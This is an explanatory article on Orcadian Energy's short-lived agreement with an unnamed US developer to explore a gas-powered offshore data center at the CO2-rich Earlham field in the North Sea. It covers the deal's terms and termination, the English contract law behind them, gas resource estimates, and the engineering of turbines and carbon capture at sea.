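# Orcadian Energy's ended agreement for a data center at a North Sea gas field

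## The company, the gas field and the plan for a data center at sea

On 5 October 2026 Orcadian Energy, a small British oil and gas company, announced the end of an agreement with an unnamed US developer of offshore data centers. The two had signed it on 2 September to explore a data center in the North Sea that would run on gas from Orcadian's Earlham and Orwell fields. The stated reason, OEDigital reported, was that Earlham's scope and timeline did not fit the developer's near-term plans. Nobody had built anything, and two days after the termination Orcadian wrote in its *Earlham Gigagrid Update and Investor Meet Company* that it had not yet designed an offshore platform. Orcadian keeps the license to the gas and says it is talking to other possible partners.

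### Orcadian Energy

Orcadian's shares trade on AIM, the London Stock Exchange's market for small and growing companies. AIM sets no minimum market value for companies joining it. Instead, each company must retain a "nominated adviser", a finance firm that judges whether it is suitable for the market and keeps it to the rules. Orcadian is small even by AIM's standards. The share-data site ticker.app listed its market value as about £10 million in November 2026, with the shares at around 12p.

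Orcadian produces no oil or gas. Orcadian Energy's *Results for the half year ended 31 December 2025* (2026) has no line for sales in its income statement, and the directors expect the company's discoveries to contribute to British energy supply "in the 2030s and beyond". Orcadian holds UK offshore licenses, which give a company the sole right to look for and produce oil and gas in a given patch of sea, though it still needs separate consent for each development. The regulator, the North Sea Transition Authority (NSTA), awards the licenses and takes them back when companies give them up.

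Orcadian hopes to make money from oil and gas discoveries that earlier owners drilled and then relinquished. It takes on the license cheaply, works out a new way to develop the find and then seeks a partner with the money to do it. Somebody else has already paid to prove that the oil or gas is there, but the earlier owner usually had a reason for leaving. At Lowlander, one of Orcadian's oil discoveries, the reason is hydrogen sulfide, a poisonous and corrosive gas that Orcadian says caused every previous plan to fail. At Pilot the oil is thick and slow to flow, and at Earlham the problem is carbon dioxide.

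As of March 2026 the company had interests in five licenses:

| License | Orcadian's share | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| P2244 | 18.75% | Pilot, a heavy-oil discovery that Ping Petroleum operates |
| P2482 | 100% | Elke and Narwhal, oil discoveries |
| P2634 | 50% | Fynn Beauly (heavy oil) and Lowlander (light oil), with Serica Energy as operator |
| P2650 | 50% | Shallow gas prospects without a discovery so far |
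| P2680 | 100% | Earlham, Orwell and the undrilled Clover prospect |

Two of these shares are about to grow. Investegate's *Orcadian Energy (ORCA) RNS Announcements* lists an announcement from 11 November 2026 on an expected rise to 100% of P2650, and another from 16 November on a doubling of the interest in P2634. Neither announcement concerns the data center plan, which involves only P2680.

### Why the gas is still in the ground

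Earlham and Orwell lie in the southern North Sea. Baxtel, a data center directory, puts the site about 95 km east-north-east of Great Yarmouth, on the Norfolk coast. Companies have produced gas in the area for decades and are now removing some of their old platforms and pipelines, while wind developers are moving in. The planned 1.4-gigawatt (GW) Norfolk Boreas wind farm is close by.

Talisman Energy discovered Earlham in 1995. In 1996, BP drilled a well there intended for both appraisal and production, at a high angle so that it ran through 1,559 meters of gas-bearing rock. Orcadian Energy's *Farm-out of Earlham and Orwell* (2024) gives the rock's porosity, the share of its volume made up of pores, as 18%, and describes it as permeable enough for gas to flow without fracturing or other treatment. When BP tested the well, it flowed at more than 30 million cubic feet a day. But the gas turned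 out to be 49% carbon dioxide and 9% nitrogen, neither of which burns, according to Offshore's *Orcadian sees gas/power potential in newly offered North Sea license* (2024). BP cut the test short and abandoned the well.

The remaining 42% was methane, the part that a gas company can sell. Britain's gas network accepts gas only within a narrow range of heating values, so a producer sending Earlham's gas ashore would first have to remove more than half of it, and then deal with the carbon dioxide. Steve Brown, Orcadian's chief executive, told Energy Voice that anyone producing low-calorie gas has to find a network willing to take it. For three decades, nobody found one that made the effort worthwhile.

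Orwell, by contrast, was an ordinary gas field that produced more than 300 billion cubic feet before it was decommissioned, meaning its wells were plugged and its equipment removed. Orcadian thinks new wells could recover a little more gas, which it wants mainly to blend with Earlham's to raise the average methane content to 50%.

The NSTA offered Orcadian the license in May 2024, in its 33rd licensing round, and Orcadian Energy's *33rd Round Licence Awards* (2024) confirmed in August that the two sides had signed. The license also covers Clover, an undrilled prospect that Orcadian estimates at 153 billion cubic feet of gas, with a 38% geological chance of success. If successful, Clover would be a conventional gas project, and the data center plan does not depend on it.

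Orcadian estimates that Earlham has 114 billion cubic feet (bcf) of recoverable gas and Orwell has 31 bcf, a total of 145 bcf. One bcf is about 28 million cubic meters. The Earlham figure covers only methane, not the carbon dioxide and nitrogen that would come up with it. The company classes the gas as "2C contingent resources". "Contingent" means that drilling has proved the gas exists but no one has committed to a project to produce it. Once a company has a commercial project and intends to carry it out, the recoverable gas can be reclassified as "reserves". "2C" is the middle of three estimates, between a cautious 1C and an optimistic 3C. The 145 bcf is therefore Orcadian's own best estimate of what a project could recover, and OEDigital noted that no independent expert has verified it.

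### From a cable ashore to a data hall offshore

If the gas is not worth piping, a power station at the field can burn it and send the electricity out by cable. Engineers call this gas-to-wire. Orcadian has proposed some form of it at Earlham since winning the license, always with equipment to capture the carbon dioxide and pump it back underground. The buyer of the electricity has kept changing, though.

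In 2024 Brown described to Energy Voice a floating power station of 70 to 100 megawatts (MW) that would plug into the substation at Norfolk Boreas. He estimated that the wind farm's export cable would have room for another 100 MW more than 90% of the time, and that when it was full, power prices would be negative anyway. By December 2024 the planned station had grown to 300 MW. Its designer was now The Marine Low Carbon Power Company, a joint venture that was to take half of Earlham and Orwell and sell power when wind and solar output fell short. It also hoped to share cables with wind farms. A year later the plan included power for AI, though the computers would still be on land. In Orcadian Energy's *Convertible Loan Notes* (2025), Brown said the field was "intended to support data centres around the M25", the motorway that circles London.

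They moved offshore on 16 July 2026. In Orcadian Energy's *Earlham & Orwell gas development concept* the company announced that its preferred scheme was now a power station with a data center beside it, at the field. This was some seven weeks before the agreement with the US developer. (The summary of DCD's *Orcadian Energy terminates data center agreement for North Sea gas field* puts the agreement itself in July, but Orcadian's own announcement of it dates from September.)

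The scheme has three platforms connected by bridges. The first holds the wells, two to produce gas and one to inject carbon dioxide. The second holds the power station. The third holds the data hall, probably on its own jacket, the steel frame that supports a platform above the seabed. Orcadian calls the scheme the Earlham Gigagrid and was setting up a company, Earlham Gigagrid Ltd, to develop it. A subsidiary of that company would take over license P2680, if the NSTA agrees. One purpose of the separate company is to let outside investors put money into the data center project without buying into Orcadian's oil.

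The first phase would supply about 200 MW of IT load, which is the power that the computing equipment alone draws. The power station would have to generate noticeably more than that, because a data center also needs electricity for pumps, cooling and lighting, and loses some in conversion. Equipment to capture and compress carbon dioxide would use more still. Orcadian suggested that more power stations and halls could later bring the total to over 1 GW, but it did not say which gas would fuel the additional stations.

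The plan is still tentative, as Orcadian acknowledges. In July it wrote that it and its consultants had "conceived an approach to the design" of the platforms, and it warned readers not to prejudge the final layout. It had not chosen a turbine that can run on such poor gas. w.media's *Orcadian pitches 200 MW offshore data center on CO2-laden gas field* (2026) noted that the company had only begun to prepare the first report that the NSTA requires, and that every later consent depended on the regulator's response. After the award in 2024, Brown saw no reason why Orcadian could not have a full field development plan ready within 12 to 24 months, but 26 months after the license was offered, the company was only starting the report that comes before such a plan.

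Orcadian does not intend to build the power station or the data hall itself. It expects the developers of both to come from two groups of buyers. Hyperscalers are very large cloud companies such as Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. Neoclouds (Orcadian writes "neo-scalers") are newer companies, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, that rent out computers for AI work. Orcadian would bring the license, the gas and the concept. This is the only realistic arrangement for a company worth £10 million, but it means that the project cannot go ahead until a much larger company wants it.

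### What Orcadian claims for a site at sea

Orcadian gives three reasons for putting a data center offshore. A fourth is to save its own stranded gas field. This reason probably came first, because Orcadian was looking for a customer for the gas two years before the data center was proposed, but the other three could still be valid.

Orcadian described an offshore site as "far from anyone's backyard". Local opposition is a real concern for data centers: DCD reported that in September 2026 the board of Loudoun County in Virginia, which has the densest cluster of data centers in the world, voted to pause new applications. But the southern North Sea has other users. When the NSTA awarded licenses in the 33rd round, it added a clause that obliges the winners to work with the holders of wind leases, and Norfolk Boreas is next to the site. The project would also need a data cable to shore, and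 Brown lists the local authorities where it might land among the bodies he will have to talk to.

The second advantage is cooling. Practically all the electricity a computer draws ends up as heat, so 200 MW of IT load produces about 200 MW of heat that must be removed continuously, and a platform is surrounded by cold water. Orcadian wants to pair this with direct-to-chip cooling, in which liquid carries heat away through plates mounted on the processors. The physics is sound enough, but Orcadian itself said in October that it "remains to be established" whether equipment packed as tightly as in the newest data halls on land can work on a platform, with salt water, weight limits and a different set of permits.

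Finally, the data center would not draw power from the national grid. Orcadian calls the supply islanded, meaning that the power station would feed the data center directly and neither would be connected to the onshore network. energy-pedia's *UK* (2026), which reprints the whole July announcement, lists what this would make unnecessary: high-voltage transformers or converters, a power cable to shore, a pipeline for the gas and another for the carbon dioxide. The directors add that the project would need no subsidy and would add no hidden costs to other people's bills.

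An islanded data center at Earlham also could not draw on the grid if a turbine stopped, as one on land can, so it would depend on whatever spare capacity its owners had paid to put on the platform. Under the 2024 scheme, the power station could have sold its output to anyone on the British electricity market through the wind farm's cable. Without a cable, it would have only one customer, and Orcadian has to find that customer before anyone will pay for the wells.

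## The agreement and how it ended

Orcadian announced its first data center partner at 7 a.m. on 2 September 2026, in a notice that Investegate lists under the title "Earlham Gigagrid update". The text, which energy-pedia reprinted, calls the arrangement a "joint development agreement", but the two companies had only agreed to spend 90 days finding out whether they wanted to make a deal.

Orcadian passed on only the unnamed partner's description of itself as "an integrated infrastructure owner and compute operator". The partner's strategy is to develop the offshore platform that houses the computers, own or finance the computers, and sell computing capacity to customers under contract. Brown added that the partner had a new approach to putting computers offshore, but he did not describe it. The announcement gives no figure for the partner's size or funding and does not state whether the partner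 has customers or has ever put a data center at sea.

A hyperscaler such as Google or Microsoft, the kind of company Orcadian hoped to attract in July, could fill a data hall with its own work. The partner would have had to find companies to rent the computers, so the Earlham project would have depended on selling electricity to the partner and on the partner selling computing to its customers. The description also leaves out the wells and the power station. In July Orcadian had expected data center companies to build the power station as well as the hall, but the September announcement does not specify who would build it.

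### The terms

The agreement was non-exclusive, so Orcadian could keep offering the same gas to other data center companies and the partner could keep looking at other sites. One of the terms mentions "ongoing discussions with third parties" about a competing deal, which suggests that Orcadian was already talking to someone else when it signed.

The 90 days began on the day of the announcement and would have ended on 1 December. In that time the companies were to carry out due diligence, test whether the project could be profitable, and negotiate a definitive "energy-to-compute transaction". Due diligence is the checking a company does before it commits money, and the partner would presumably have wanted to check the gas estimates and the license. In the announcement, Orcadian's directors said they believed that Earlham could supply power at a competitive cost, subject to the commercial validation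 work. Orcadian did not say what form the transaction would take. It could have been a contract for electricity, a share of the license or a jointly owned company.

Neither side had to sign, finance or complete that final deal, even if the studies went well. Neither paid the other anything when they signed the agreement, and the announcement does not specify who would pay for the studies. By contrast, in Orcadian's earlier deal over the same gas, The Marine Low Carbon Power Company agreed in December 2024 to pay $2.2 million for its half, according to Energy Voice's *Orcadian farms out 50% stake in North Sea assets*.

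The partner also had an option to buy exclusivity until 1 March 2027, 90 days after the first period would have closed. Exclusivity would have barred Orcadian from granting competing rights over Earlham, Orwell or any other part of license P2680, and required it to end talks with others about a competing deal. This would have been a significant concession, since it would have tied Orcadian to one possible customer for about six months from signing. But the announcement left the fee for the option "to be agreed".

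Either side could also leave "for convenience", meaning without showing that the other was at fault, on 10 business days' notice. The announced terms made no exception for a period of exclusivity. Under those terms, Orcadian could have taken the fee and given notice soon afterwards, and a careful partner would have wanted protection against this before paying. The full contract may have included it, but Orcadian published only a summary.

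### How much of this was binding

Orcadian has not said which country's law governed the agreement. English law seems a reasonable guess for a London-listed company with a British license, and under it the companies would have been free to walk away before signing a final deal even if they had not written that down. In *Walford v Miles* (1992), the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, held that a bare agreement to negotiate "has no legal content" and that a party to negotiations may withdraw "at any time and for any reason".

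However, English courts will enforce a promise not to negotiate with anyone else if it covers a fixed period and the other side gives something in return, or if the parties sign it as a deed, according to *Agreements to agree & lock-out agreements (exclusivity agreements)* by the law firm Freeths. The Earlham option would have met this test once the partner had paid a fee, but it was weak until then. Courts generally refuse to enforce an agreement to agree on a missing term unless the contract contains an objective way to settle it, such as a market formula or an expert's decision. Orcadian's announcement mentions no such method for setting the fee. Without one, Orcadian could probably have blocked exclusivity by turning down every offer.

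Even a properly paid-for exclusivity agreement would have given the partner limited protection. Freeths notes that damages for breaking one tend to cover wasted costs, not lost profits. If Orcadian had sold the gas to a rival in January 2027, the partner might have recovered what it had spent on engineers and lawyers, but not what it had hoped to earn from a data center.

### Compared with a lease, a power contract and an investment decision

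The September agreement was much closer to a first conversation than to a commitment worth billions of dollars, though news reports about data centers use "agreement" for both.

A long lease is at the other extreme. The tenant promises to pay rent for many years, and the developer borrows against that promise. *Financing the Data Center Boom* (2026), by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, describes long leases to financially strong hyperscalers as the foundation on which lenders finance data centers. Such tenants often pay property taxes, insurance and maintenance on top of the rent. Data Center Frontier's *300 MW Hyperscaler Lease Validates Applied Digital’s AI Infrastructure Financing Model* reports that Applied Digital, an American developer, announced a 15-year lease with a hyperscaler in April 2026. The lease covers 300 MW of IT load, 50% more than the first phase at Earlham, and made up to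 $600 million of further funding possible. Orcadian had nothing comparable to show a lender, because the partner had not promised to rent anything. By the partner's own account of its business, Orcadian would not have been the landlord anyway, because the partner would have owned the platform and signed up the customers.

The contract Orcadian needs is more likely to be a power purchase agreement, a long-term contract that sets the terms on which a power station sells its electricity. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the buyer can be either the data center's developer, who then supplies power to tenants as part of the lease, or the tenant itself. The partner would have fitted the first arrangement, and Brown called it "a natural customer for the power". But it had not yet bought any, and the announced terms did not set a price, a quantity or a number of years, which are the figures that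 matter most for a power station with no cable to shore.

A final investment decision comes later still, when the companies in a project commit themselves to building it. Oil companies long used their own definitions of it, and the industry's common system for classifying oil and gas, the Petroleum Resources Management System, added one only in 2018. A presentation published by SPEE (2021), the Society of Petroleum Evaluation Engineers, quotes this definition, which requires the participating companies to have firmly agreed to the project and to the capital it needs. Orcadian uses the same system to classify its 145 bcf of gas, which the September announcement still called contingent resources. The agreement brought no capital and no decision to build, so it gave Orcadian no grounds to change that classification.

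There is nothing improper about an agreement this loose at such an early stage, because a company that has not designed a platform has nothing to lease. But an investor would have been wrong to take "joint development agreement" to mean that development had started.

### The termination

The agreement ended after 33 days, with 57 of the 90 days left. Orcadian published its notice, "Termination of joint development agreement", at 7 a.m. on Monday 5 October, according to Investegate, and OEDigital reported its contents the same day.

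Orcadian said that Earlham's scope and timeline did not suit the partner's "near-term deployment priorities". This is believable, since a company that wants to install computers soon has good reason to avoid a gas field without wells, platforms or consents. Yet the partner could have known most of this before it signed, because Orcadian had published the plan in July, with the approvals still to come. Perhaps the partner's checks showed that the work would take longer than it had assumed, or perhaps its own plans changed in September. The wording may also be a polite way to describe some other disagreement. "Scope" is especially vague, since it could refer to the size of the data hall or to how much would have to be built before the hall had power. The partner has given no public account.

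When the agreement ended, the partner had never taken up the exclusivity option, and the two sides had never agreed a fee for it. Neither owes the other anything. The agreement, as announced, had not given the partner any share of license P2680, so it had no share to return.

Brown told investors that the joint work had "materially advanced our understanding" of what a data center at Earlham would need. He called Orcadian's view of the opportunity "undiminished" and said it was still talking to "a number of other potential partners". He may have meant companies it was already talking to during the agreement, because the non-exclusive terms had allowed Orcadian to keep its other talks going throughout September.

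### What the companies have not disclosed

It is not clear which company wanted to leave. OEDigital writes that the companies ended the agreement, which could mean that they decided jointly or that one gave notice and the other accepted it. The partner seems more likely to have wanted to leave because the stated reason concerns its priorities, but this is an inference. If one side gave the full 10 business days' notice and the agreement ended on 5 October, it must have given notice by about 21 September, less than three weeks after the signing. If the two agreed to skip the notice period, the decision could have come much later.

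Orcadian has also not published what the joint work found. Its update of 7 October does not mention the partner or the ended agreement. In it, Orcadian says that it "has learned a lot" about the feasibility of an offshore data center over the last few months. Its evidence that the computers could fit on a platform is a desktop comparison with press reports about a data center on land in Memphis, Tennessee. It also gives an estimate of the price of power, which it describes as internal, unverified and still subject to validation. Commercial validation was one of the purposes of the 90 days, so at least that part of the work seems to have been unfinished when the agreement ended. The partner may have contributed engineering knowledge that Orcadian is keeping confidential, but none of it appears in the update.

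In September Orcadian said that it intended to commission a competent person's report within the 90 days. In such a report an outside expert assesses a company's oil and gas, so it would have given the partner, or any later one, a more reliable figure than Orcadian's own estimate of 145 bcf of gas. Orcadian has not said whether it ordered the report. OEDigital noted that the estimates were still unverified when the agreement ended, so no finished report had replaced them. Orcadian can commission one without this partner, and the next partner will presumably ask for it.

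### The date of the signing

DCD wrongly reported on 12 October that the agreement was signed in July, and a Baxtel news item the next day also referred to a July agreement. Baxtel's own history of the site lists the events in the right order, with the project in July, the agreement in September and the termination in October.

The July announcement, which energy-pedia also reprinted, reports no agreement with any data center developer. Brown says in it that Orcadian would invite hyperscalers and neoclouds to take part "at the right stage". The mix-up is understandable, since the July and September announcements are about the same project and the September title does not mention an agreement.

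The companies stopped a little over a third of the way through a 90-day process. This makes it less likely that the partner completed a detailed technical study of Earlham, and more likely that it met an obstacle it could recognize early, such as a long timeline. With the mistaken signing date of 16 July, they would have worked together for 81 days, and a reader could reasonably conclude that they had studied the project thoroughly and rejected it.

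### Since October

Orcadian has not announced a replacement. Investegate's list of its notices, which runs to 24 November, has no title that mentions a new data center partner or an independent report on Earlham's gas. The only resource update, from 16 November, concerns another license, P2634. Companies on AIM must publish price-sensitive news promptly, but they may delay it during negotiations. The list is therefore fairly good evidence that Orcadian had not signed a new partner by late November, though it may have been close to doing so. It could also have commissioned a report on the gas without announcing it.

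The company mentioned Earlham again on 21 October, after the British government approved production from Jackdaw, a gas field elsewhere in the North Sea. In Orcadian Energy's *Government approval for the Jackdaw development*, Brown said the decision showed that the Earlham plan would "not founder on an ideological objection to gas or oil". This is a generous reading of an approval for another company's field. Brown described Jackdaw as "fully developed", while Earlham has yet to get past the first report to the regulator. The approval may make the government look friendlier to new gas, but it doesn't give Orcadian consent or a customer. Orcadian classed the statement as not material to its performance.

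In November, Orcadian Energy's news was mostly about its other licenses. *Orcadian to present a Licence Update on IMC* advertised a 19 November investor presentation on P2634 and P2650, but not P2680. The last notice on the list, the company's *CLN conversion*, is about converting £50,000 of its debt into shares.

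## From gas to electricity, and the carbon dioxide back underground

When Orcadian said that Earlham's "scope" did not suit the partner, it may have meant the power station as much as the data hall. The station would have to burn gas that is about half carbon dioxide, capture nearly all the carbon dioxide in the exhaust and pump it back into the rock the gas came from. Engineers have done each of these steps separately, but nobody appears to have combined them at sea on this scale. Even if it all works, Orcadian's gas would probably power the first phase for less than ten years.

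### How long the gas would last

Orcadian has not disclosed a production rate or a field life, as w.media noted in July. The announcement that energy-pedia reprinted says only that the company would sell the gas "over the operational phase of the data centre". The figures below are rough calculations from the resource estimate, not Orcadian's forecast.

Burning the 145 bcf of methane, 114 at Earlham and 31 at Orwell, would release about 139 petajoules of heat, or 38.7 terawatt-hours (TWh). A net efficiency of 35% to 45% seems a fair range for Earlham after the power station has run its own capture equipment and compressors, which would leave 13.5 to 17.4 TWh of electricity. The servers in the first phase would draw 200 MW, and cooling, pumps and losses might bring the total to 220 to 240 MW, or about 2 TWh a year.

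| Net efficiency | Total load | Years of gas from Earlham and Orwell | Years if Clover succeeds too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 240 MW | 6.4 | 13 |
| 40% | 230 MW | 7.7 | 16 |
| 45% | 220 MW | 9.0 | 19 |

So the gas would last roughly six and a half to nine years. At 1 GW of IT load, the size Orcadian has suggested for later phases, it would last less than two years.

The calculation assumes full output until the last day. Wells slow down as the pressure in the rock falls, so the station would have full power for fewer years, and its output would then decline. But a new data hall takes time to fill with computers and does not always draw its maximum load, which would make the gas last longer. The amount of recoverable gas is a bigger uncertainty. The estimate is Orcadian's own and is unaudited, and because it is the middle case, recovering less is about as likely as recovering more. The company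 gave no low or high case in July or September.

Even nine years is shorter than Applied Digital's hyperscaler lease, which runs for 15. Supplying Earlham's first phase for that long would take about 240 to 340 bcf, and Orcadian would be nearly 100 bcf short at best.

The undrilled Clover prospect could fill the gap. Its estimated 153 bcf would roughly double the life of the project, but a well has only a 38% chance of success. That figure covers only the geology, so a successful well could still find gas that is not worth developing. Brown told Energy Voice in 2024 that Clover could connect to Earlham, but its owner might prefer to sell ordinary gas ashore. A customer deciding whether to build at Earlham would be wise to count only the 145 bcf.

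### The wells and the blend

In its half-year results in March, Orcadian Energy said the field owners would provide little more than a wellhead tower with a metering skid, from which they would sell unprocessed gas to the power station. Whoever owns the station would either clean the gas or burn it as it is.

At the efficiencies assumed above, the station needs 44 to 62 million cubic feet of methane a day. Only about half the fuel is methane, so the two production wells would have to deliver around twice that volume, about nine-tenths of it from Earlham. If both wells tap Earlham, each must produce about 40 to 55 million cubic feet a day. BP's well produced just over 30 million a day in a short test. Rock as permeable as Earlham's may well support a higher rate, so the test result doesn't rule out the plan. But Orcadian has not published figures to show that two wells are enough, and offshore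 wells are expensive.

Orwell's gas is supposed to raise the average methane content to 50%, but there is slightly too little of it. Earlham's 114 bcf of methane would come up with about 133 bcf of carbon dioxide and 24 bcf of nitrogen, so its gas is about 42% methane. Adding all 31 bcf from Orwell would raise that to 48%, assuming Orwell's gas is almost pure methane. If the operator held the blend at 50% from the start, Orwell would run out with more than a quarter of Earlham's methane still in the ground, and the turbines would have to burn the remaining gas at 42% methane.

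It is also unclear how Orwell's gas would reach the power station. The July announcement mentions neither new wells at the decommissioned field nor a pipeline from it to Earlham. In March Orcadian had described Orwell as a further opportunity for when Earlham was under way, but by July it was counting Orwell's gas as part of the power station's fuel.

### Burning low-grade gas

A gas turbine works like a jet engine connected to a generator. A compressor forces air into a combustion chamber, fuel burns in it, and the hot gas spins the turbine on its way out. The fuel enters through nozzles that the manufacturer normally sizes for natural gas, which is mostly methane.

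Carbon dioxide and nitrogen take up room in those nozzles without adding any heat. Engineers compare fuels by their Wobbe index, the heating value divided by the square root of the gas's density relative to air, which indicates how much heat a given nozzle delivers at a given pressure. Carbon dioxide lowers the index because it dilutes the methane and is much denser. A blend of half methane and half other gases, mostly carbon dioxide, has a Wobbe index only about 37% of pure methane's. To get the same heat from this blend, the turbine needs twice the volume of fuel and about three and a half times the weight, so it needs larger valves, pipes and nozzles. The extra gas also has to pass through a turbine designed for a certain flow of air.

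Inert gas also absorbs heat, so the flame burns cooler and more slowly, and it can go out when the turbine starts or when the load drops suddenly. This would be a serious problem for a data center without backup power from the grid.

The gas is still usable. Steelworks use turbines with specially designed combustion chambers to generate electricity from waste gas that contains much less energy than Earlham's. But a turbine at Earlham would also have to fit on a platform, run reliably far from a workshop and work with a capture system. Orcadian has still not announced a choice of machine.

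### The 2024 design and the 2026 concept

Two years ago Orcadian had a plan to solve the turbine problem. Its partner at the time, The Marine Low Carbon Power Company, planned to remove enough carbon dioxide from the gas that the LM6000, a widely used General Electric turbine derived from an aircraft engine, could run on it. A second system, from the Norwegian company Capsol Technologies, would then capture the carbon dioxide in the exhaust. The carbon dioxide from the gas and the exhaust would be combined on its way back underground.

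| | December 2024 design | July 2026 concept |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 300 MW power station | About 200 MW of IT load; station size not given |
| Customer | Grid users, when wind and solar output is low | A data center, all the time |
| Turbine | LM6000 | Not chosen |
| Carbon dioxide in the fuel | Partly removed before combustion | Apparently burned with the methane, after blending with Orwell gas |
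| Carbon dioxide in the exhaust | Capsol's process | Capture process not named |
| Injection into | Earlham, Orwell or a nearby storage site | Earlham |
| Scope 3, against a conventional development | Under 5% | Under 10% |

Cleaning the fuel first allows the use of a standard turbine with a long record. It also removes some of the carbon dioxide before air dilutes it, when it is easier to separate. However, it requires another processing plant on a crowded platform. Without that plant, the same carbon dioxide has to go through the turbine and the exhaust system. Orcadian has not explained why it dropped the earlier arrangement from its description, and a future partner could bring it back.

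The power station in the 2024 plan was also easier to move. IPC's *Marine Low Carbon Power Company*, a page by one of the joint venture's owners, describes a platform that installs itself and can move to a new field about once every eight years. Crews would replace worn turbine cores and overhaul them on land. The gas at Earlham would last about eight years, so the owners could have towed the station away when it ran out. If the station ran only when wind and solar output was low, it would also have used the gas more slowly than a 300 MW station running all the time. The data hall in the 2026 concept would run all the time, and Orcadian has not said what would happen to it after the gas runs out.

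### Catching the carbon dioxide

Only 3% to 5% of a normal gas turbine's exhaust is carbon dioxide, according to Gas Turbine World, a trade magazine, so a capture plant has to treat a large volume of gas to capture a little carbon dioxide. Earlham's exhaust would have a higher concentration, because about 0.9 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the reservoir would pass through the turbine for every tonne produced by burning the gas. That would make each tonne easier to capture, but the plant would have nearly twice as much carbon dioxide to capture in total.

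The usual method is to wash the exhaust with amines, chemicals that bind carbon dioxide when cool and release it when hot. The heat generally comes from steam that could have generated electricity. According to Gas Turbine World, the efficiency loss can reach eight percentage points or more in a combined-cycle plant, which uses a gas turbine's hot exhaust to raise steam for a second turbine. The magazine adds that the capture plant typically costs at least as much as the power station and doubles the land needed.

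Capsol uses hot potassium carbonate instead, a salt dissolved in water that turns into potassium bicarbonate as it absorbs carbon dioxide. Capsol Technologies' *Decarbonizing gas turbines* sets out the process, which works roughly like this:

1. The exhaust leaves the turbine at 500 to 600 °C and gives up much of its heat to gas that the system has already cleaned.
2. Compressors raise the pressure of the cooled exhaust, because the solution absorbs carbon dioxide much better under pressure.
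3. The exhaust passes through a packed bed, a tower full of material that spreads the liquid over a large surface, and the liquid takes up the carbon dioxide.
4. The liquid flows to a vessel at atmospheric pressure and releases the carbon dioxide. Electric compressors supply the heat for this by squeezing the vapor from the process until it is hot enough to use again.
5. The cleaned gas, still under pressure and now reheated by fresh exhaust, expands through a turbine of its own and generates electricity.

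Capsol says that the last step generates more electricity than the capture process uses. Elsewhere it advertises capturing more than 200,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from each 50 MW turbine "without energy penalty". This may be true compared with an open-cycle turbine, which does not use the heat in its exhaust, but a combined-cycle plant would generate electricity from that heat. The real energy penalty is the electricity that the owner could otherwise have generated from the exhaust, and Capsol's pages do not include a figure for it.

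The process has advantages at sea because it needs no steam system and, Capsol says, its solvent barely degrades, so supply boats would carry fewer chemicals. But little evidence is available to check these claims. Capsol Technologies' *CapsolGT®* gives the capture rate as "up to 95%" in the text and as 99% or more in the list of performance figures. Global Flow Control's *Capsol Advances First Commercial Gas Turbine Carbon Capture Plant* reports that Capsol has signed a memorandum with an American utility for what would be the first commercial-scale plant of this kind, but that the plant still needs an investment decision.

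### Has anyone done this at sea?

Two companies have studied floating or offshore power stations of about Earlham's size, and they disagree about using amines to capture the carbon dioxide. TiGRE Technologies' *Feasibility Study* (2020), supported by a British government grant, examined a 200 MW station at a gas field in the southern North Sea. TiGRE judged amine capture unlikely to be viable offshore, because the absorber towers would be too big and heavy and boats would have to bring fresh solvent and take away sludge. It preferred either to freeze the carbon dioxide out of the exhaust at about −120 °C or to burn the gas in pure oxygen, which leaves an exhaust of mostly steam and carbon dioxide. TiGRE also objected that amine systems respond slowly, because it wanted a station that could start and stop as a wind farm's output changed. A slow response would matter less for a data center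 with a steady load.

The Norwegian company Ocean-Power reached the opposite conclusion in 2026. CLIMIT's *Carbon capture from gas power*, a summary by the Norwegian state program that paid for most of the study, describes a floating gas power plant with amine capture that would deliver 200 to 220 MW and capture at least 95% of its carbon dioxide, about 800,000 tonnes a year. It would fit on a barge 147 meters long and 60 meters wide, with a weight of about 23,000 tonnes before fuel and supplies. Ocean-Power intends to build for coastal industry and offshore customers. A barge offers far more room than a platform on legs, and Earlham's plant would have to capture at least twice as much carbon dioxide for the same electricity.

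Both companies were studying concepts they hoped to sell, so neither verdict is neutral. What people have built is more useful evidence. CLIMIT notes that gas turbines have run on floating installations for decades, but nobody has tested the marine versions of amine capture in full-scale operation. JPT's *Study Finds Compact Carbon-Capture Modules Feasible on Offshore Production Facilities* gives deck space and marine conditions as reasons success on land is hard to repeat offshore.

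Experience on land is also limited. Gas Turbine World names only one commercial case of solvent capture from a gas turbine, in Bellingham, Massachusetts. That plant treated about 15% of the exhaust of a 300 MW power station until around 2004. Net Zero Teesside, a planned power station on the English coast, aims to capture up to 2 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and in March 2024 GE (2024) still expected it to be one of the first of its kind.

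No offshore gas power station with carbon capture appears to be operating at near 200 MW, so an AI company that wants computers running soon has an obvious reason to let another company build the first one.

### Back into the reservoir

Burning 1 bcf of methane makes about 53,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Burning Orcadian's 145 bcf would make 7.7 million tonnes, and the carbon dioxide already in Earlham's gas would add about 7 million. If the gas lasts six and a half to nine years, the operator would have to inject 1.6 to 2.3 million tonnes a year through a single well. That is about as much as Teesside is meant to capture each year.

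First the operator has to dry the carbon dioxide, because it corrodes steel when wet, and compress it until it is almost as dense as a liquid. The weight of the carbon dioxide in the well then helps push it into the rock. As a rule of thumb, compression takes roughly 100 kilowatt-hours a tonne, so Earlham would need a constant 20 to 25 MW for compression alone. An ordinary gas power station of the same output would need about half as much.

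Orcadian hopes that injecting carbon dioxide will help it recover more gas, and calls the plan an enhanced gas recovery scheme. As gas leaves a reservoir, the pressure falls and the wells slow down. Brown told Energy Voice in 2024 that he wanted to put back both the carbon dioxide that comes up with the gas and the carbon dioxide from burning it. Measured at the surface, about 271 bcf of mixed gas would come out of Earlham and up to 278 bcf of carbon dioxide would go in, some of it from burning Orwell's methane. Carbon dioxide packs more tightly than methane at depth, so the pressure would still fall, but much more slowly than without injection. Orcadian has not said whether its 114 bcf already includes the extra gas.

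Orcadian also argues that Earlham must be able to hold carbon dioxide, since it has done so for geological ages. This is good evidence that the rock above the reservoir is sound, but weaker evidence about the wells that Talisman and BP drilled through it in the 1990s. A storage permit, if Orcadian needs one, would presumably depend on both the rock and the wells.

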